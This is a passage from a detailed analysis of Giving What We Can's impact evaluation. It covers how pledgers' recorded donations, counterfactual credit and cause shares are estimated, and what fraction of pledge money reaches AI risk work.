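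Of the 475 non-recorders surveyed, 48 replied. Twenty confirmed that they had given nothing to highly effective charities, and 28 said the record was wrong. The 23 who supplied a new figure had given an average of about $4,800. Whitfield calculated that if the other non-recorders were like those who replied, almost $25 million in donations would be missing from GWWC's records, more than all its ordinary pledgers had recorded that year. His calculation seems to leave out the 20 people who had given nothing. Including them cuts the estimate to about $15 million, which would still be surprisingly large.

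GWWC therefore tried again with 50 non-recorders who had ignored the survey. It emailed them all and also followed up with 25 on LinkedIn. Eight answered, and the six who gave a figure for their 2023 donations to highly effective charities all reported zero.

In the original survey, only 42% of the non-recorders who replied had given nothing. If the two groups were alike, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But that calculation excludes the other two people who answered the follow-up. One had donated but didn't know how much had gone to highly effective charities, and the other believed they had given to such charities. Counting only the second as a donor raises the probability to about 4%, and counting both raises it to about 13%, too high for most researchers to call the difference significant.

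Whitfield still thinks that most of the people who neither recorded donations nor answered the follow-up gave nothing to highly effective charities. Someone who had kept the pledge would probably be glad to say so, so donors should have been more likely than non-donors to answer. He doesn't conclude that none of the non-respondents gave, since some people never saw the emails and others ignore surveys regardless of what they donate.

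If none of the non-recorders who ignored the original survey gave, only about one non-recorder in twenty donated in 2023. About 65% of the people who had signed before that year recorded nothing, so roughly 40% of active pledgers would have given to highly effective charities. (The evaluation later describes 40% as the share who may not be giving, but its own figures imply 60%.) The true share of donors could be much higher, because finding no donors in a sample of six is statistically compatible with as many as 46% of the non-recorders who ignored the survey having given. In that case, about two-thirds of all pledgers donated.

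A pledger who reports no donations for a year hasn't necessarily broken the pledge. Most people who answered the follow-up said they planned to give in future or had lacked the income to give in 2023. The question asked about donations to highly effective charities, so a pledger who had paid an independent AI safety researcher could truthfully have answered zero.

### How GWWC arrived at 114%

To estimate what pledgers actually gave, GWWC multiplies recorded donations by a recording coefficient. Its main evidence is the same survey of 825 people. GWWC divided them into four groups by how much they had recorded. In each group, it took the average correction from people who supplied a new figure and applied it to everyone who had said their record was wrong. It then spread the total over everyone it had invited, which assumes that the records of those who didn't reply were right on average.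 Finally, it scaled the result up to all pledgers in the group.

| Recorded for 2023 | People invited | Missing per person invited | Pledgers in the group | Missing in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 475 | $281 | 5,274 | $1.48 million |
| Up to $5,000 | 184 | $1,261 | 1,726 | $2.18 million |
| $5,000–$25,000 | 78 | −$169 | 929 | −$0.16 million |
| Over $25,000 | 88 | $11 | 182 | $0.002 million |

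The unrecorded donations come to $3.5 million, 15% of what these pledgers had recorded. Most of that money came from people who had recorded a small amount but given much more. The estimate for that group depends on 14 people, who had recorded $27,900 in total and said they had given $182,500. Whitfield warns that repeating the survey with a different sample could produce a much higher or lower figure.

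GWWC gave this estimate of 115% half the weight in its average for ordinary pledgers. The rest came from three other estimates:

- 129%, from what 88 people in the same survey said they had given since signing (20% of the weight)
- 108%, from a separate survey that left out non-recorders (20%)
- 127%, from the previous evaluation (10%)

The average is 118%. The largest donors keep better records, and GWWC's survey of them gave a coefficient of 102%. Weighting the two figures by how much each group had recorded gives 114%. Pledgers recorded $28.5 million for 2023, so they gave about $32.5 million, roughly $4 million of which they did not record with GWWC.

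The previous evaluation used 127%. Its method would have given about 131% on the new data, so the coefficient fell mainly because GWWC now assumes much less about people who don't reply. GWWC's conservative estimate is 100%, which assumes that overreporting cancels out the unrecorded gifts. This assumption has some support. Pledgers whose only entries for 2023 were recurring donations were considerably less likely to answer the survey than others who had recorded donations, which suggests that some of those entries were out of date.

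### How much giving pledgers credit to GWWC

GWWC also asked pledgers how much of their pledge donations to high-impact charities they would still have made if they had never encountered GWWC. In the larger of two surveys of ordinary pledgers, 261 people answered, and 17 chose "I really have no idea". GWWC converted the other 244 answers into numbers, crediting itself with 95% of a person's donations if they would have given close to none, half if they would have given roughly half as much, and nothing if they would have given about the same.

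GWWC divided the pledgers in this survey into five groups, each accounting for a fifth of the money recorded in 2023, so the top group contained far fewer people than the bottom one. GWWC suspected that it had influenced people who didn't reply less than those who did, so it assumed that its influence on them was half as large, or a quarter as large in its conservative estimate.

| Average given in 2023 | Response rate, by value of donations | Credited to GWWC by those who replied | If its influence on the rest was half as large | If it was a quarter as large |
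| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $120,000 | 61% | 41% | 33% | 29% |
| $43,000 | 64% | 39% | 32% | 29% |
| $19,000 | 54% | 60% | 46% | 39% |
| $9,700 | 41% | 67% | 47% | 37% |
| $3,200 | 26% | 68% | 43% | 30% |
| All five groups | – | 55% | 40% | 33% |

If *c* is the share that respondents credit to GWWC, *r* is the response rate and *d* is the assumed influence on everyone else relative to respondents, the adjusted share is:

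*c* × (*r* + *d* × (1 − *r*))

This gives 41% × (0.61 + 0.5 × 0.39), or 33%, for the top group and 68% × (0.26 + 0.5 × 0.74), or 43%, for the bottom group.

The discount lowers the bottom group's figure much more because so few small donors replied. Without the discount, the two groups are 27 percentage points apart. Halving the influence on non-respondents cuts the gap to 10 points, and quartering it leaves almost no gap. Whitfield says that GWWC has no strong reason for these particular discounts, so the size of the difference between large and small donors is very uncertain.

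The difference is probably real, though. GWWC asked similar questions of people who donate through its platform without a pledge, and their response rates varied less with the size of their donations. The group that gave most, averaging $53,000, credited GWWC with 10% of their giving, while the other groups credited it with 31% to 43%. The pattern was less clear among the 130 pledgers who answered the relevant questions in the survey of recording accuracy. Those who gave $5,000–$25,000 credited GWWC with 67% of their giving, compared with 56% among smaller donors and 43% among larger ones.

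GWWC combined the two surveys with older evidence to get its counterfactuality coefficient, the estimated share of donations that people would not have made without it:

0.55 × 40.2% + 0.30 × 37.6% + 0.15 × 26.0% = 37.3%

That figure covers ordinary pledgers. GWWC also contacted 29 of its largest donors, and 19 answered. It excluded two who gave more than $1 million a year and said GWWC had not affected the amount. The other 17 credited it with 16% of their giving, or 14% after the discount. Large donors gave about a fifth of the money, so including them lowers the overall coefficient to 32.7%. The conservative figure is 26%.

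On these estimates, GWWC caused about $10.6 million of the $32.5 million that pledgers gave in 2023. The large donors in its analysis gave an average of $343,000 each that year, of which about $47,000 would be due to GWWC. If one of them funds AI safety, most of that money would probably have gone to charity without GWWC.

### Why these answers are weak evidence

A person who signed in 2016 and gave $8,000 in 2023 can only guess what they would have given without GWWC. They might have heard about effective giving from a friend instead, or started donating later, or spent the money on a bigger flat. They may overstate GWWC's influence because they are reporting it to GWWC itself. They may also understate it if they like to think they would have been just as charitable without a pledge.

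In the survey of recording accuracy, three people with no recorded donations gave answers implying that GWWC had made them give less, apparently because they misunderstood the question. One had apparently counted payments into a donor-advised fund, an account that holds money for later donations, in one answer but not the other. The other two pledged in November 2023 or in 2024, with start dates backdated to 2022, so the pledge can hardly have reduced most of their giving in 2023. GWWC left all three out of its calculation.

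The surveys also measure GWWC's total influence, including its recommendations and community as well as the pledge. About 15% of the people who said GWWC had influenced their giving did not name the pledge as a factor. The surveys have no comparison group, such as people who considered signing and decided against it. Even that comparison could mislead, because people who sign are probably more generous to begin with. Whitfield suggests that future evaluations should check the survey answers against outside evidence.

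### Experiments with small promised gifts

An experiment can separate the effect of pledging from the generosity of the people who pledge, because the researcher randomly chooses who is invited to pledge.

Andreoni and Serra-Garcia tested this at the University of California, San Diego (*The Pledging Puzzle*, 2021). Their 512 participants signed up for two laboratory sessions a week apart. In the first, the researchers asked each participant to donate $5 to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households in Africa. One group could give immediately or refuse, another could promise to give the following week or refuse, and a third could choose any of the three options. A week later, the researchers asked those who had promised a donation to confirm or cancel it.

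| Options in the first session | Gave at once | Promised | Broke the promise | Gave in the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Give now or refuse | 31% | – | – | 31% |
| Promise or refuse | – | 66% | 47% | 35% |
| Give now, promise or refuse | 21% | 48% | 71% | 35% |

The last two columns cover people who received no thank-you note. Twice as many people said yes when they could put off paying, but the share who ended up giving rose by only about four percentage points, which could easily be chance. People who promised when they could have given at once were the least likely to keep their promise. Andreoni and Serra-Garcia think many of them were undecided and wanted to avoid the discomfort of saying no.

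A thank-you email sent on the day of the promise had a larger effect. Among people who could choose any of the three options, it cut the share of promises broken from 71% to 48% and raised the final rate of giving to about 46%. Only about 95 people in this group promised, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Those who received the email also reported feeling more pressure to donate.

Fosgaard and Soetevent (2018), in *Promises Undone*, studied a real fundraising drive in November 2016, when volunteers for the Danish Refugee Council, a humanitarian charity, went door to door in Copenhagen. Householders could pay in cash or by phone, and 327 said they would pay by phone later. The researchers had randomly assigned the volunteers to respond in one of three ways: simply accept the promise, ask how much the person would give, or ask and then write the amount on a flyer and sign it.

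| What the volunteer did | Promises kept | Average received per promise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted the promise | 23% | 16 kroner |
| Asked for an amount | 29% | 22 kroner |
| Wrote the amount down and signed it | 36% | 23 kroner |

These averages are worth about €2–3 and count unpaid promises as zero. Firmer promises seem to have helped, but the differences in money received were not statistically significant, and there was only weak evidence that more people kept their promises. When the University of Copenhagen (2022) publicised the final version of the study, Fosgaard and Soetevent's *I will donate later!* (2022), it reported that at least 60% of those who promised a gift never paid.

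The Danish results also show that comparing people who pledge with people who don't can be misleading. About 45% of those whom the volunteers asked for an amount refused to name one. They gave significantly less than people who named one, but they would probably have given little anyway. Most of the apparent benefit of pledging disappeared when the researchers compared everyone in the randomly assigned groups. Comparing GWWC's pledgers with other donors would have the same problem.

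The most encouraging result comes from *Give more tomorrow* (Breman 2011), which reports two experiments in which charities asked monthly donors to increase their contributions immediately, in one month or in two months. Donors agreed to larger increases when they could commit to them in advance, and the effect lasted. GWWC's discontinued extra pledge was also called Give More Tomorrow. Because Breman studied existing donors, her experiments are better evidence on how to increase donors' gifts than on how to recruit new donors.

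### The trial of GWWC's pledge page

GWWC has run an experiment on its website, though it measured interest in pledging rather than donations. According to *Pledge page (options trial)* by EA Market Testing, a project that studies marketing for effective altruism groups, GWWC showed visitors one of three layouts at random between April and July 2021. The original layout had three boxes, with the 10% Pledge highlighted in the middle. The second moved the 1% option to the middle and highlighted it instead. The third had a single box for the 10% Pledge and listed the alternatives in smaller text below.

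| Layout | Visits | Clicked any pledge button |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three boxes, 10% in the middle | 2,588 | 2.20% |
| Three boxes, 1% in the middle | 2,686 | 1.71% |
| One box for 10%, others below | 2,718 | 2.69% |

The single box did best, and Google's testing software gave it an 80% chance of being the best of the three. Its advantage over the original page was inconclusive, since the software's estimates ranged from 18% fewer clicks to 76% more. The layout that highlighted the 1% option did clearly worse than the single box. EA Market Testing suggests that too many choices may make people hesitate, or that a prominent smaller pledge makes 10% seem like more than anyone needs to give.

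The trial counted clicks on the 1% and 10% options equally, and it didn't track whether people went on to sign or donate. Although its results can help GWWC design its page, they can't show whether pledging makes people give more.

### From a $5 gift to a lifetime pledge

The broken promises in these experiments came mostly from people whom someone had just asked for money. Many GWWC pledgers go to its website on their own initiative and sign with nobody waiting for an answer, so fewer of them should be promising just to escape an awkward conversation. Consistent with this, between 48% and 71% of each group that signed between 2016 and 2022 recorded a gift in their first year, well above the follow-through rate in Copenhagen. People who sign at GWWC's conference booths may be less reliable, because their situation is closer to that of someone asked for money at the door.

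The stakes are also much higher for a 10% Pledge. Keeping one on a $60,000 salary means giving $6,000 every year for decades, through house purchases, children and spells without work, whereas keeping a $5 promise takes one payment a week later. A promise that had no effect on a $5 gift might still change how someone plans their finances, and a thank-you email that works for a week may do nothing for a pledge that someone made eight years ago.

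The reason people keep promises may carry over better than the percentages. In the mathematical model that Fosgaard and Soetevent use, a person's gift depends on how much they want to give for its own sake, *v*, how much they care about looking generous, *γ*, and how costly it feels to break a promise, *r*. If payment is due almost at once, the gift is:

*v* + *γ* × *r* / (1 + *r*)

When breaking a promise carries no penalty, *r* is zero and the person gives only *v*, the amount they would have given without promising. As the penalty rises, the gift approaches *v* + *γ*. If *v* is $1,000 and *γ* is $500, the person gives $1,000 when *r* is zero, $1,250 when it is 1, and nearly $1,500 when it is very high.

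GWWC members make their promise in public, which makes it harder to break, but they can stop giving without friends or colleagues noticing. The model suggests that the pledge will have the most effect on people who would feel bad about breaking it even if nobody found out. It also suggests that regular contact from GWWC could help, as the thank-you emails did in San Diego. GWWC could test this cheaply by sending reminders or thanks to a random half of its pledgers, although it would need to check that the messages increased giving and not just reporting.

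A direct test of the pledge would be much harder. GWWC could randomly show some visitors a page that persuades more people to sign, then compare the later donations of everyone who saw each version. In the 2021 trial, the best layout produced about 27 more clicks than the worst, from roughly 2,700 visits to each. If each of those extra clicks had led to a new pledger giving $5,000 a year, annual donations would have risen by $135,000. One visitor to the other page who gave that much could have hidden the effect.

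## Donations sorted by cause: how much goes to AI risk

Giving What We Can (GWWC) pledgers probably donate between $1 million and $10 million a year to AI risk work. A reasonable middle estimate is $4.6 million, about 9% of their total donations. The range is wide because GWWC sorts gifts into broad cause areas, none of which covers AI alone, and because a few very large donors could change the total by themselves.

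### How GWWC sorts the gifts

For its evaluation of 2023 and 2024, GWWC listed every organisation for which pledgers had recorded a donation. It then classified by hand the 100 that had received the most money and 30 picked at random from the rest. It gave each of these a cause area, such as animal welfare, and a label showing how confident GWWC was that the organisation was highly effective.

| Label | Which gifts get it |
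| --- | --- |
| Top | Gifts to charities or funds that GWWC recommended in the year of the gift |
| Standout | Gifts to programmes that GWWC's platform supports, that an evaluator such as GiveWell recommends, or that help effective giving in general, for example by raising money for effective charities in one country |
| Unspecified | Payments into donor-advised funds, entries such as "Total donations in 2023", and gifts to once-recognised programmes that had already closed |
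| Unknown | Everything else |

Whitfield leaves unspecified gifts out of the calculation, which in effect assumes they went to the same mix of recipients as the others. Money in a donor-advised fund should reach some charity eventually, but GWWC can't tell which. Gifts to closed programmes are probably recurring entries that nobody cancelled, and GWWC corrects for those separately when it estimates how much pledgers actually gave.

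Giving What We Can (GWWC) counted $66.9 million in pledge donations over the two years, including those from Trial Pledges. The 100 largest recipients received 77.8% of the money, or about $52 million. GWWC could sort $49.3 million of that by cause, which left only about 5% of it unspecified.

It matters more that the $66.9 million excludes the largest donors, pledgers who give more than $1 million a year on average. GWWC leaves them out when it measures its own influence, but their gifts still add to what each cause receives.

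The results for smaller recipients are also less reliable. A random sample of 30 represents all the organisations outside the top 100, which together received 22% of the money. GWWC made larger organisations more likely to enter the sample and then added up the dollars each had received, so it counted size twice and the results lean towards the bigger organisations in this group. GWWC also used whatever name the pledger had typed, so an organisation listed under two names could miss the top 100 even if its combined total was large enough.

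### How much goes to highly effective charities

GWWC uses the labels to calculate its effectiveness coefficient, the share of donations that go to charities it counts as highly effective. Its best guess counts both top and standout recipients. They received 91.1% of the money that GWWC could sort among the 100 largest recipients, but only 52.4% in the random sample. Weighting the two groups by their share of all donations gives:

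0.778 × 91.1% + 0.222 × 52.4% = 82.5%

That figure covers recorded gifts. GWWC thinks pledgers give another 14% without recording it, and assumes that this money is half as likely to reach a highly effective charity:

(82.5% + 0.14 × 41.3%) / 1.14 = 77.4%

With only 30 organisations in the sample, the 52.4% could easily be 18 percentage points too high or too low. An error that large would change the overall result by about four points, so the estimate of roughly three-quarters is fairly reliable if one accepts GWWC's labels.

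The conservative estimate of 50.2% counts only top recipients, so it depends heavily on how many charities GWWC recommends. In 2023 GWWC recommended more than 20 charities and more than 10 funds, but in 2024 it recommended only five of each, mainly because it had changed its approach to research. A charity could therefore have lost its top label in 2024 even if its work was as good as before.

These labels are a poor guide to the quality of AI safety giving. For global catastrophic risks, GWWC recommends only funds, not individual organisations, so a direct gift to an AI safety organisation in 2024 couldn't count as "top". Such organisations also have fewer ways to be labelled "standout". *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026), a review of the field by a GWWC manager, lists Founders Pledge as the only impact-focused evaluator that covers AI risk. An AI safety group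 that isn't on GWWC's platform can easily be labelled "unknown", and an independent researcher almost certainly will be.

The coefficient also treats a dollar for malaria nets and a dollar for AI safety as equally effective. In a comment on *GWWC's 2025 impact evaluation (executive summary)* (Whitfield, 2026), Whitfield explained that this is largely a practical choice, since GWWC tries not to favour one worldview. He acknowledged that people who hold any particular worldview should therefore think GWWC achieves less per dollar than its overall figures suggest. Someone who values only work on catastrophic risks, for instance, would have to replace the 77% with the much smaller share that goes to that area.

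### Shares by cause

GWWC's evaluation of 2020–2022 gave these shares, using an older set of cause areas:

| Cause area | Pledge donations | Other donations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human wellbeing | 65% | 43% |
| More than one cause, or unknown | 17% | 29% |
| Creating a better future | 11% | 15% |
| Animal welfare | 7% | 13% |

The "other donations" came from people who gave through the platform without a pledge. Both columns include only charities and funds that received more than $500,000 over the three years, so they leave out most small AI safety projects.

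AI risk falls under "creating a better future", which received about a sixth as much pledge money as human wellbeing. This isn't surprising, since Giving What We Can began with a pledge against poverty. The Against Malaria Foundation had received $8.6 million by March 2022 (University of Oxford, 2022).

Donors without a pledge gave a larger share of their donations to long-term future causes than pledgers did. This may be because EA Funds, which ran the Long-Term Future Fund, also ran the donation platform until GWWC took it over in 2022. Many donors without a pledge had presumably come to the platform to give to one of the EA Funds.

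The comparison is less certain because GWWC couldn't assign some of the money to one cause. Among pledgers, this unassigned money was a larger share of donations than everything given to "creating a better future". Some donors record their gifts less precisely for convenience. In a comment on GWWC's 2026 strategy post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a pledger named Christoph Eggert said he logs all his gifts under Effektiv Spenden, a German donation platform. He divides them among several of its funds but doesn't want to update four or more entries whenever the proportions change.

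If the unassigned money was split among causes in the same proportions as the rest, the share of pledge donations that went to the future was 11 / (65 + 7 + 11), or 13.3%. *My impact assessment of Giving What We Can* uses this figure to estimate GWWC's value to someone who cares mainly about that cause. The true share could have been from 11%, if none of the unassigned money went there, to 28%, if all of it did. The equivalent share for donors without a pledge was 21%.

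These percentages are dated. GWWC has since replaced "creating a better future" with global catastrophic risks, and it now sorts climate change and building the effective altruism movement separately. Whitfield's evaluation of 2023–2024 shows the newer split in charts of the money each cause received, but its text does not give the percentages. For 2025, GWWC sorted the recipients in a spreadsheet accompanying the evaluation, but the summary on its website, *2025 Impact evaluation*, has no breakdown by cause.

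Such shares can change quickly in the wider field. With help from Anthropic's AI model Claude, Moore roughly estimated where money from more than 70 effective giving organisations went. Excluding the two largest, Coefficient Giving and GiveWell, the share for global catastrophic risks fell from about 30% in 2024 to 20% in 2025. It fell because donations to other causes grew. Total donations through the remaining organisations rose from about $340 million to $490 million, while the amount for catastrophic risks stayed at around $100 million.

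### How much of the catastrophic-risk money is for AI

GWWC groups AI with pandemics and nuclear war, so its figures don't show how much goes to AI alone. Even a complete list of recipients wouldn't fully separate the causes, because it would include pooled funds such as GWWC's Risks and Resilience Fund. Some projects also belong to two causes. Giving What We Can's newsletter *10,000 pledgers and the impact of strategic giving* (2025) describes a meeting on biological risks where the biosecurity group NTI | bio discussed safeguards for AI in biology, which a donor could reasonably count as work on pandemics or on AI.

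Someone on the Effective Altruism Forum asked how the money for "creating a better future" was divided among climate, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI. The answer was that AI probably received most of it, judging by which organisations had received donations. This is plausible, because the obvious choice for a GWWC donor who wanted to create a better future was the Long-Term Future Fund, which spent most of its money on AI safety.

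Other evidence suggests that AI's share was smaller. The question on the forum implies that the old category included climate change, which appeals to many donors with no particular interest in AI. GWWC's platform also supports work on pandemics. The catastrophic-risk news in its August 2025 newsletter came entirely from two biosecurity organisations, NTI | bio and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. A newsletter is weak evidence of where donors send their money, but it shows that people who choose this cause area on GWWC's site will see more than AI.

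The AI share could range from about 50%, if many donors chose climate or biosecurity groups, to about 90%, if donors gave mostly through the Long-Term Future Fund.

### An estimate in dollars

The annual amount for AI risk is:

pledge donations × share for catastrophic risks × AI's part of that share

Pledgers gave more than $50 million in 2024, by GWWC's count. Pledgers other than the excluded large donors gave an average of about $33 million a year in 2023 and 2024. If the $50 million includes only recorded gifts, adding the 14% that GWWC allows for unrecorded gifts raises it to $57 million.

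For the share of donations going to catastrophic risk, the middle value is 13%, the share in 2020–2022. The high value is 20%, Moore's estimate for effective giving organisations other than the two largest. The low value is 7%, which would mean the share has roughly halved since 2022. That could happen without anyone giving less to the cause if donations to global health grew much faster.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Estimate if only this input changes |
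| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pledge donations per year | $33 million | $50 million | $57 million | $3.0–5.2 million |
| Share for catastrophic risks | 7% | 13% | 20% | $2.5–7.0 million |
| AI's part of that share | 50% | 70% | 90% | $3.3–5.9 million |

The middle values give $50 million × 13% × 70%, or $4.6 million. The low values give $1.2 million and the high values give $10.3 million. Both extremes are unlikely, since every input would have to be wrong in the same direction.

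The share of donations going to catastrophic risks is the most important input and the one GWWC could most easily improve. A yearly table with a separate line for AI would remove much of the uncertainty. This would take little extra work because GWWC already sorts recipients by hand, although it would still have to decide how to divide gifts to pooled funds.

The amount pledgers give to AI risk has probably grown since 2024. GWWC reports that pledge donations rose by 20–30% in 2025. If AI risk kept the same share, it received $5–6 million that year.

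People without a pledge add a smaller sum. They gave $23.5 million through GWWC's platform in 2023 and 2024, excluding any donor's giving in a year when that donor gave more than about $140,000. If the 21% share from 2020–2022 still applied, and the same 70% of it went to AI, they would have given about $1.7 million a year to AI risk.

With $4.6 million a year, pledgers could pay for more than 70 grants the size of the Long-Term Future Fund's $62,150 grant for a debate experiment. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest AI safety funder, moved about $1 billion in 2025. Around half of that went to global catastrophic risks, nearly 80 times the $6.5 million that pledgers would have given to the same area on the middle estimate.

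Some of the $4.6 million would have reached AI safety without GWWC. GWWC's surveys suggest that it caused about a third of pledgers' giving, which would be $1.5 million a year for AI risk. The true figure may well be lower if many of these donors already cared about AI risk, but the surveys don't show whether GWWC's influence differs between donors to different causes.

### How one donor can change the split

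One person without a pledge gave $10 million to the Giving Green Fund, which supports work on climate change. Whitfield left this gift out of the 2023–2024 figures and noted that it would have dramatically changed the split by cause.

Donors without a pledge gave $23.5 million, excluding the $10 million climate gift. If 15% of that $23.5 million went to catastrophic risks, those causes received $3.5 million. Adding the climate gift raises the total to $33.5 million and lowers the share for catastrophic risks to 10.5%, although the amount given to them hasn't changed. If GWWC had still grouped climate with the other threats to the future, the same gift would have raised that category's share from 15% to 40%. A reader who assumed that most of the category was for AI would have wrongly concluded that AI safety funding had boomed.

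Spreading large gifts over several years makes such jumps smaller. Giving Green, the organisation behind the fund, received about $50 million from an anonymous donor in 2025 and chose to spread its grants over two years, so Moore's figures for the organisation include only about $30 million for 2025. GWWC could also publish each cause's share with and without its ten largest gifts, which would show whether a change came from one donor or many.

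The same problem affects the estimate for AI. The totals of $50 million and $33 million differ by $17 million a year, most of which presumably came from the excluded large donors. Part of the gap may be growth, since the smaller total is an average of 2023 and 2024. The middle estimate assumes that the large donors divide their money among causes as other pledgers do. The total for AI would be about $3 million if they gave nothing to AI safety, and about $20 million, twice the top of the range, if they gave it everything.

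More donors of this size may be on the way. Moore expects a wave of new wealth that could bring the largest increase in funding that effective giving has seen, and names Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, as someone who took the 10% Pledge as a student. But Moore stresses that nobody knows when this money will arrive, or whether its owners will give it away on effective altruist principles. A pledger who earned $46 million in a year and gave a tenth of it to AI safety would contribute $4.6 million, matching the middle estimate for all the others combined.

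## Models of what one more pledge is worth to AI safety

Giving What We Can (GWWC) estimates that each new 10% Pledge brings highly effective charities about $15,000 that they would not have received otherwise. If new pledgers divide their gifts among causes as earlier ones did, only about $1,700–2,000 of this will go to work on global catastrophic risks, including AI. At that rate, a dollar spent on GWWC raises slightly less than a dollar for such work. A donor who cares only about AI risk would therefore probably do better to fund AI safety work directly.

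### From $100,000 to $15,000

For each of 35 years, Whitfield multiplies the $8,491 that a pledger who records donations gives annually by the share of pledgers he expects to still be recording, then sums the results. These shares add up to about 10.4, so the average pledger counts for a little over ten full years of donations. He then makes four adjustments.

| Step | Multiply by | Amount left |
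| --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded gifts over 35 years | – | $88,199 |
| Add unrecorded gifts | 1.14 | $100,600 |
| Discount later gifts by 3.5% a year | 0.61 | $60,960 |
| Keep only gifts to highly effective charities | 0.77 | $47,192 |
| Keep only gifts that GWWC caused | 0.33 | $15,446 |

As a formula, the value of a pledge is:

*V* = *ρ* × *ε* × *κ* × Σ *D* × *P*(*t*) × (1 − *δ*)ᵗ

Here *D* is the $8,491, *P*(*t*) is the share of pledgers recording a gift *t* years after signing, and *δ* is the 3.5% discount rate. The sum runs from year 0 to year 34. The other three terms are the recording, effectiveness and counterfactuality coefficients.

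The discount rate comes from the Green Book, the British government's guide to appraising public spending. A gift made 20 years after signing counts for 49% of its value. Whitfield discounts later gifts because a charity can't choose between spending and investing the money until it arrives.

With more sceptical inputs, including a 5% discount rate, the value of a pledge falls to $5,824. Grilo (2025), in *Giving multiplier of Giving What We Can*, got a higher figure of $21,400–24,000 by fitting curves to the average donations of people who signed in each year from 2009 to 2022. In his simplest model, average giving falls by 3.9% a year. But he gave more weight to groups with larger donations and more years of data, which favours early pledgers. Among people who signed between 2019 and 2022, average giving fell by 11–29% a year. There are only a few years of data on these groups, but they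 are probably more like new pledgers, so GWWC's lower figure seems safer.

GWWC's 2025 evaluation again valued a pledge at about $15,000, even though it found that pledgers drop out faster and that those who stay give increasing amounts. If those two changes roughly cancel out, a larger share of the $15,000 must come late in a pledger's career.

The same evaluation raised the estimated value of a Trial Pledge to $5,000, more than double Whitfield's earlier estimate of $2,185. That earlier estimate included $637 from gifts during the trial and $1,548 from the one-in-ten chance that the person would go on to take the 10% Pledge.

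### Two ways to count the value of pledges

To work out what it achieved in a given period, GWWC has to decide when a pledge counts. Under the Lifetime Giving Method, when someone signs, it takes credit for everything it expects to cause that person to give. Under the Realised Giving Method, it takes credit when pledgers donate, regardless of when they signed.

If someone signed the pledge in 2016 and gave $8,000 in 2023, the first method counts that gift in 2016, as part of a forecast, and the second counts it in 2023. Adding the two results would count the same money twice, so GWWC averages them. If the forecasts are right, the two results should agree over a long enough period.

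For 2023 and 2024 combined, the Lifetime Giving Method produced an estimate of $21.6 million and the Realised Giving Method $19.3 million, an average of $20.4 million. The two estimates had been much further apart in 2020–2022, at $29.8 million and $9.3 million a year. The realised figure hardly changed between the two evaluations, rising to $9.6 million a year. The lifetime figure fell to $10.8 million a year because fewer people signed the pledge and GWWC expected less in future gifts from each of them.

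### Why the giving multiplier fell from 30 to 6

The giving multiplier is the number of dollars GWWC causes to go to highly effective charities for each dollar it spends. For 2023 and 2024, Whitfield added $7.0 million from donors without a pledge and subtracted $3.9 million for what GWWC's staff could have given if they had worked elsewhere:

($20.4 million + $7.0 million − $3.9 million) / $3.9 million = 6.0

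For the subtraction, GWWC assumes that its staff could earn twice as much in other jobs and would give half of those earnings away. It also treats all of its spending as salaries, so the subtracted amount equals its total costs and lowers the multiplier by 1. Several outsiders have told GWWC that it overestimates what its staff could earn, which would make the multiplier slightly too low.

| | 2020–2022 | 2023–2024 | 2025 |
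| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Giving multiplier | 30 | 6 | 7 |
| Spending per year | $0.76 million | $1.96 million | $2.3 million |
| New 10% Pledges per year | 1,200 | 725 | 1,080 |
| Spending per new pledge | $630 | $2,700 | $2,100 |
| Value credited per pledge | $24,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |

GWWC's spending per new pledge more than quadrupled after 2022. This measure overstates the cost of recruiting a pledger, since GWWC also runs a donation platform and supports existing members, but the increase is real. Whitfield calculates that the multiplier for 2023–2024 would have been about 17 if costs had stayed at their earlier level. Some of the extra spending was the one-time cost of leaving Effective Ventures.

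Part of the fall came from changes in method. GWWC now expects giving to decline after people sign, and it excludes more gifts from large donors without a pledge, because those donors said GWWC had hardly affected how much they gave. Whitfield thinks some of these corrections should apply to 2020–2022 as well, so the original figure of 30 was probably too high.

The multiplier of 7 for 2025 comes from $16 million raised at a cost of $2.3 million. Giving What We Can attributes the improvement to growth, including a 35% rise in the pledge donations it caused to go to highly effective charities. It expects a larger budget in 2026 to put downward pressure on the multiplier.

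GWWC's conservative multiplier for 2023–2024 is 0.9, meaning it would have raised slightly less than it spent. The estimate uses conservative recording, effectiveness and counterfactuality coefficients and assumes that staff could earn four times their salaries elsewhere, which alone lowers the multiplier by 2. Whitfield thinks it very unlikely that all these assumptions are right and treats 0.9 as a lower bound. The equivalent figure for 2020–2022 was 9, so GWWC can no longer claim that even conservative assumptions make it look highly cost-effective.

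### What the next dollar achieves

An average multiplier may not show how much additional money would raise. If GWWC's first $1 million raised $10 million and its second raised $2 million, its average multiplier would be 6, but a donor who supplied the second million would have raised only $2 per dollar given.

CEARCH estimated this marginal value for 2025, first as a multiplier of about 13 and later as 10. Its spreadsheet, *GWWC Cost-Effectiveness*, values a new pledge at $8,659, a little over half of GWWC's figure. The two amounts aren't directly comparable, because CEARCH converts all giving into equivalent donations to GiveWell's top charities, so a gift to a charity half as cost-effective counts as half a gift. GWWC instead classes each charity as either highly effective or not.

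CEARCH also uses evidence from outside GWWC's surveys. It credits GWWC with 45% of pledgers' giving, more than GWWC does, and adds 34% for people who keep their pledge but never report their giving. But after discounting, it expects a pledger to give for the equivalent of only 8.4 years. It then allows for effects that GWWC leaves out, such as pledgers going on to work for effective charities.

The most important difference is the adjustment for diminishing returns. CEARCH assumed that other funders would cover the first 70% of GWWC's budget. It assigned 10 units of benefit to the first tenth of the budget, 9 to the second, and so on down to 1 for the last. The last three tenths produce 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 of the 55 units, or 11% of the benefit for 30% of the money. GWWC's rough guess for the last 30% was 10%, but CEARCH called the uncertainty "radical".

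CEARCH's forecast of 1,095 new pledgers for 2025 was almost exactly right, but it underestimated costs by using GWWC's average for 2020–2022, about $700,000 a year. Replacing that with the $2.3 million GWWC actually spent cuts the multiplier from 10 to about 3.

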